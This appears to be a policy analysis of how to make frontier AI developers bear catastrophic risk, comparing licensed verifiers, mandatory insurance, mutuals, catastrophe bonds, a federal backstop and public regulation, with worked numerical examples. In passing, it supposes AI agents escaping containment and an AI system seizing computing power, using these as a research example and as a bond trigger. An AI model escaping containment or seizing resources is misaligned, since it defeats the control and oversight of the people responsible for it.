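An independent verification organization is a private body that a government licenses to certify AI developers. The government sets the safety goals, and competing verifiers work out how to test for them. Weil, who opposes the current versions, attributes the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the policy analyst Dean Ball. The nonprofit Fathom has turned Ball's version into model legislation.

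Supporters argue that legislators understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules go out of date. A verifier could hire specialists and change its tests as soon as a new kind of model appeared, without waiting for a new law. Competition should also push verifiers to improve their methods.

A verifier collects the information but doesn't promise to pay anybody. If it certifies a dangerous developer, it could lose its licence or its reputation, but the victims would have to recover their losses from the developer. Weil therefore expects that verifiers chosen and paid by developers will be lenient, as credit rating agencies were.

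Letting developers choose their verifier could weaken the standard even if every verifier were honest. Suppose each of five verifiers has an independent 60% chance of failing a borderline developer. The developer would have a 40% chance of passing with one verifier, but a 92% chance of passing with at least one if it could try all five.

The government could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers. But Weil replies that it would need technical expertise to second-guess their judgements, and that verifiers are used because the government lacks that expertise.

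Gregory Allen defends verifiers in his CSIS report, which Fathom funded. He argues that they would differ from rating agencies because they would need a public licence, and because bills in Connecticut and Ohio bar their staff from working for or owning shares in the companies they verify. These rules remove some conflicts of interest, but the verifier still depends on the developer's fee. Gujarat's regulator could also decertify auditors, but false reports remained common until the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them centrally and checked their work with repeat tests. A law on AI verifiers could copy at least the central payment and the repeat tests.

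Certification can also weaken a developer's incentives if it protects the developer in court. Under the Ohio bill, which was still in committee in August 2026, courts would presume that a certified company was not liable for harms in the category the verifier had checked. Victims could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company had engaged in intentional misconduct, misled the verifier or hidden a serious risk.

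Suppose a developer has a 1% annual chance of causing $10 billion of harm and could pay for that harm in full. A safeguard that halves the risk would reduce its expected liability by $50 million a year, so it would be worth buying at $30 million a year. If certification shields the developer from four-fifths of claims, the same safeguard saves it only $10 million a year, so it would buy the safeguard only if the verifier required it.

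### Required insurance

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurer do the verifier's job. The insurer could employ the same specialists or hire an outside evaluator, but it would lose money if their assessment was too favourable. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, and it could do both without judging whether an AI model is safe. Drivers, contractors and nuclear operators already have to show that they can pay for harm they might cause.

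He thinks insurers need only a price at which they are willing to take the risk, not the exact probability of a catastrophe. The ambiguity loading, the extra premium insurers charge when a risk is hard to estimate, would then give developers an incentive to be open.

Requiring insurance would also give insurers more power than they have over most customers, because a developer that could not buy cover would have to stop or change what it was doing. Weil accepts this, and says a developer unable to afford the premium probably shouldn't continue as before. That is reasonable if the insurer refused because the developer was dangerous. But an insurer may also refuse because it is short of capital or already covers too many businesses that use the same model, and the requirement would then stop careful developers as readily as careless ones.

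If the law required each developer to carry $2 billion of cover, the premium would be $120–200 million a year at Trout's quoted prices of 6–10% of the limit. The richest developers could afford that, but the ordinary market might supply only a quarter of the cover.

A $2 billion policy would also add little to what victims could recover from a judgment-proof developer, one that can't pay for all the harm it causes. If a developer with $50 billion of assets caused $500 billion of harm, the policy would raise the amount available to victims from 10% of their losses to 10.4%. The policy's main benefits would be an assessment by someone with money at stake, and a payment that victims could still collect if the developer went bankrupt.

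### A mutual or a pool

Trout wants a narrower insurance requirement, for only major developers and only catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He thinks requiring insurance against everyday failures would achieve less, because customers and ordinary liability already do more to discourage them.

Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that a company owns to insure only itself. If a developer puts $2 billion into a captive and underestimates its own risk, it loses its own money, so nobody outside the company has a reason to correct the estimate. He thinks that without this ban, large companies such as Google and Microsoft would choose captives, while smaller developers would have to pay very high premiums or go without cover.

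*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) argues for a mutual insurer that all the frontier AI developers would own and that would charge each of them according to its risk and activity. The mutual would also enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. The article contrasts this with the courts, where it says most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

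The best argument for a mutual is that it would fund research that helps all its members. Suppose a study of how AI agents escape containment would cost $60 million and reduce each of five developers' expected claims by $20 million. If each developer had a different insurer, no insurer would pay for the study alone, because it would save only $20 million. A mutual covering all five would have reason to pay for it, because its expected claims would fall by $100 million.

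A mutual of frontier developers would have far fewer members than the nuclear industry's retrospective scheme, which covers 95 reactors. If five developers shared a $2 billion claim equally, each would owe $400 million. The developer at fault would pay only a fifth of the claim, but members would have good reason to inspect one another beforehand. If the same fault led to a $2 billion claim against each of the five, they would owe $10 billion in total, or $2 billion each. They would be no better off than with captives unless the mutual had reinsured some of the risk. The mutual might also need their money when their revenue was falling.

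Members of a mutual would have to let it examine their unreleased models, even though their competitors would partly own it. They might also agree to lower premiums and weaken standards, since all of them would benefit. Trout answers that no single developer would control the board. He adds that federal law exempts insurers from much antitrust law but not from the ban on boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer. It might therefore have to accept a reckless member and rely on a high premium to change its behaviour.

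Trout says that if developers failed to form a mutual, the government could require them to carry cover and more or less force insurers to supply it through an underwriting pool. He expects a pool to charge more and to have a more adversarial relationship with developers. Both could be advantages in one respect, since the pool would risk outsiders' money and have less reason to trust what developers said. American nuclear operators already use both a mutual and a pool. Trout and Dattani's company might benefit from an insurance requirement, but their case for a mutual is mainly about the incentives it would create.

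### Catastrophe bonds

Investors outside the insurance industry could supply some of the missing capital. Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds for this purpose in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay them an annual fee. If a disaster met conditions written into the bond, some or all of the money would help pay for the damage. Otherwise, the investors would get their money back when the bond ended.

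For illustration, Reti and Weil assume that the catastrophe bonds would lose an average of 2% of their value a year. Investors also want a reward for taking the risk, historically about two to five times the expected loss, and more for risks they understand poorly. If that reward were four to six times the expected loss, the developer would pay 10–14% of the bond's value each year, including the 2% expected loss. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, they could support $350–500 million of bonds. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

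Each developer's fee would depend partly on an index of its safety practices. Suppose a developer pays 12% on an $83 million bond, or $10 million a year, and safer practices halve its expected loss from 2% to 1%. If investors still charge the expected loss plus five times that amount, the fee falls to 6% and the developer saves $5 million a year. This discount is much larger than in the earlier $200 million layer, where most of the price was a fixed return on capital. Bond investors might also insist on a minimum return, which would reduce the discount.

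An organisation would have to compile the index, perhaps from evaluations by groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Investors would lose money if the index was wrong, but the compiler would not. Reti and Weil compare the index to credit ratings, so it raises the same questions about who would choose and pay the compiler. Large investors could do their own research, and a bond that nobody bought at a plausible price would be a public warning about the developer's risk.

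Reti and Weil describe three possible triggers for payment:

- A court award of damages would be accurate, but victims might wait years for it.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system taking control of more than a stated amount of computing power, would allow quick payment. It might also occur without hurting anyone, or fail to occur in a disaster.
- A total for AI losses across the industry would avoid disputes about which company was responsible, but would weaken each company's incentive to be careful.

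They suggest setting the money aside after a measurable event and paying it out once a court confirms liability. A disaster would probably also lower AI companies' share prices, so investors could lose money on the bonds and their other holdings at the same time. Investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

### A federal backstop

A backstop is a government promise to pay losses above what private insurers cover. Allen proposes that Congress design one for AI but wait for better loss data before setting its terms. He prefers the layered structure of the Price-Anderson Act to the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which he worries may act as a subsidy and encourage carelessness. AIUC's 2026 industry report outlined a layered version for AI, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars.

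Suppose the industry fund is $20 billion and an AI disaster causes $50 billion of losses. Private insurers would pay the first $0.5 billion, developers would together pay the next $20 billion, and the government would pay the remaining $29.5 billion. An insurer that underpriced the risk would lose at most its share of the first $0.5 billion. Taxpayers would bear the largest share of the losses, despite having no part in assessing the developer.

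The backstop has an expected cost even if it never pays out, just as insurers charge for policies that never produce a claim because one was possible. Allen says it would cost nothing if AI proves easy to insure, since it would never pay. But if the $50 billion disaster has a 0.1% annual chance, the backstop's expected cost is $29.5 million a year, and at 1% it is $295 million. Congress could charge developers for it in advance. Allen also wants the law to define a qualifying failure, set a loss threshold and name the certifying official, to avoid years of litigation like Merck's over NotPetya.

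To get the loss data, he proposes a national database of AI incidents. Companies would have to report the most serious ones. The database's voluntary part would copy the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send that system tens of thousands of reports a year, partly because it removes their names and gives them some protection from punishment. Even Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers will make AI safer, want regulators to require standardised incident data.

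The table compares the proposals, assuming that developers remain liable for losses above the limit unless the law says otherwise.

| Proposal | Who collects the information | Who loses money if the assessment is too favourable | Who bears losses above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers | A verifier the developer pays | The verifier, only through lost business | No policy, so the developer and then victims |
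| Required insurance | The insurer or its evaluators | The insurer | The developer, then victims |
| Mutual | The mutual's staff and members | All the members | The developer, then victims |
| Underwriting pool | The pool's engineers | The insurers in the pool | The developer, then victims |
| Catastrophe bonds | The index compiler and investors | The investors | The developer, then victims |
| Federal backstop | Insurers, verifiers and an incident database | Insurers, then developers, then taxpayers | Victims, above any cap on government payments |

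### Losses above the policy limit

Private insurers, mutuals and bond investors can each lose only a fixed amount. In the next example, an insurer has sold a developer a $2 billion policy that covers two possible catastrophes.

| | $10 billion catastrophe | $1 trillion catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Annual probability | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Insurer's payment | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Insurer's expected loss | $2 million a year | $2 million a year |
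| Expected harm to the public | $10 million a year | $1 billion a year |
| Insurer's saving if the probability halves | $1 million a year | $1 million a year |
| Public's saving if the probability halves | $5 million a year | $500 million a year |

The insurer would pay up to $1 million a year for a safeguard that halved either probability. If such a safeguard against the trillion-dollar catastrophe cost $3 million a year, the insurer would have no direct financial reason to require it, even though it would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year. The insurer would also gain nothing from a measure that reduced the damage from $1 trillion to $10 billion without making the event less likely, though the measure would save the public an expected $990 million a year.

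The developer's own assets give it a financial reason to limit the damage only until losses exceed those assets plus its insurance. With $50 billion of assets and the $2 billion policy, it has a financial reason to prefer a $10 billion disaster to a $50 billion one, but not a $52 billion disaster to a $1 trillion one. An insurer might have indirect reasons to care, since a trillion-dollar disaster could ruin its investments and its other customers. But it would face those losses even without a contract with the developer, and one $2 billion policy would hardly change them.

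Weil acknowledges this limit and gives several answers, including that measures such as better containment help prevent both small and extreme disasters. This isn't true of every safeguard, since a filter for biological weapons information would do little to reduce ordinary claims. Training a much more capable model could also make the worst case far worse without changing how often smaller incidents happen.

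He would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. A regulator could then see whether an insurer had considered the trillion-dollar case. Courts could punish an insurer that misreported a test, but they would struggle to decide whether a probability estimate of 1 in 1,000 was false. An insurer that had not studied the extreme case would have little to disclose.

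Under shared liability, all developers would help pay for a catastrophe that one of them caused. Suppose there are five developers with $50 billion each, and one causes $200 billion of harm. It pays its entire $50 billion, and the other four pay $37.5 billion each. If that disaster has a 0.1% annual chance, each of the four faces an expected cost of $37.5 million a year because of one competitor, which gives it a good reason to watch that competitor. But shared liability could ruin careful developers that had no power to prevent the disaster. If the law instead divided the cost equally among all five, the developer at fault would pay $40 billion rather than $50 billion, which would weaken its incentive to prevent disasters. Neither version could cover a $1 trillion disaster, because the five companies have only $250 billion in total.

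Weil's most original proposal is punitive damages for near misses, meaning damages beyond what the victims lost. Suppose a developer with $50 billion of assets has a 10% annual chance of a serious incident, and each incident has a 1% chance of becoming a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from catastrophes is $1 billion a year. If a court charged the developer $10 billion after each incident, its expected damages would also be $1 billion a year. The developer could pay each award from its assets, but it could never pay for the catastrophe. It would therefore have a financial reason to buy any safeguard that cost less than the harm it prevented.

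The court would have to estimate how close the incident came to disaster, which is the weakest part of near-miss pricing. If the chance of disaster was 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 100, the right award falls from $10 billion to $100 million. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, while Allen's voluntary database depends on protecting companies that report them. Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by requiring reports of the most serious incidents, imposing heavy penalties for hiding them, and letting milder incidents remain confidential.

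### Insurers or a public regulator

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz make a more general case against relying on insurers to regulate. As Trout summarises it, insurers sometimes fail to prevent moral hazard, fail to cooperate with each other, or underprice risk to win customers. They may also help customers avoid liability by filling in checklists or hiding information.

Competition is an especially serious problem for Weil's proposal. He says insurers that charge too little will lose money on claims, but because catastrophes are rare, those losses may not come for a long time. Until then, an insurer with low prices and easy conditions would attract developers away from more careful insurers, much as a lenient verifier could attract them away from stricter ones.

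Trout's proposal handles this better, because developers could not leave a single mutual or pool for a cheaper competitor. He also argues that insurance reduces harm most where a company's incentives are already poor. Frontier developers are racing each other, may lack the assets to pay for the harm they cause, and do safety research that also benefits their competitors. To stop insurers from spending on lawyers instead of safety, Trout favours no-fault liability for certain catastrophes, meaning victims would not have to prove negligence. He cites workers' compensation, where injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945 after states had made employers clearly liable. Machinery and working practices also improved over those years, so insurers were probably responsible for only part of the decline.

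Another objection is that the government doesn't need to intervene at all. According to Allen, Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They expect a dedicated AI insurance market to develop, as one did for cyber risk. This is consistent with Abraham's doubts about insurers as regulators, since an insurer can pay claims reliably without making its customers safer. But a market that covers chatbot errors could still leave the largest liabilities uninsured.

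A public regulator could take the full $1 trillion of harm into account, because its decisions would not depend on what anyone could be made to pay. It could also stop a dangerous project before anyone was hurt. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls for a new federal agency with expert staff that could enforce safety testing. Its example of what can happen without one is from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations.

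Anthropic's chief executive also wants more public control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving their successors, and the overall pace of development. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out the tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The law could also block the training or use of a model whose abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safety.

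Officials who approved a dangerous model would not lose money, and they might lack expertise or give in to political pressure. A specialised agency could also become too close to the few companies it regulated. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout criticises AI companies for requesting their own regulator along with immunity from collusion laws and protection from state laws. Her concern about collusion also applies to a mutual insurer.

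The extreme cases are the strongest reason to have a regulator, because no private payer has enough at stake. Insurers could still help with smaller losses, and Weil himself wants public oversight of risks that the premium doesn't reflect. A regulator could use an insurer's inspection reports, as long as it didn't treat a low premium as evidence that a trillion-dollar disaster was unlikely.

### The law in December 2026

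The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the House had not passed by the start of December. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers to audit how they manage risk and report to federal officials. Weil says linking these audits to insurance would take an amendment.

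As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding their own requirements on AI developers' audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. It would leave generally applicable laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary, but not the full text, of a rewrite that would let stricter state laws survive. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that House Republicans hope to pass an AI bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

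States have moved faster. Connecticut has passed a law that lets it license up to five verifiers in a pilot starting in July 2027. Participation is voluntary, and a certificate will count as evidence in a company's favour in court but won't fully protect it from liability. The University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot. Careful companies may be more likely to volunteer, so a lower incident rate among participants would not show that certification had made them safer.

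Illinois SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and undergo outside audits. Allen criticises the law because the state doesn't license the auditors or set standards for their independence, and because the audit results have no legal effect. An insurer could still use the incident reports if it had access to them.

Accounts conflict on the status of California's SB 813, which would shield certified developers from tort liability. Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed that session, while Allen, whose report describes events up to August, treats it as still moving forward.

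The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators, but he warns that one company abandoning its promises could put the public at risk. InfoCom reports that he wants developers to remain subject to ordinary tort law even when they follow the new safety rules, and that he would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones. This would give developers more reason than the Ohio bill would to do better than the rules require. But none of his five principles requires developers to carry insurance, so a developer could follow all of them and still be unable to pay for a catastrophe.
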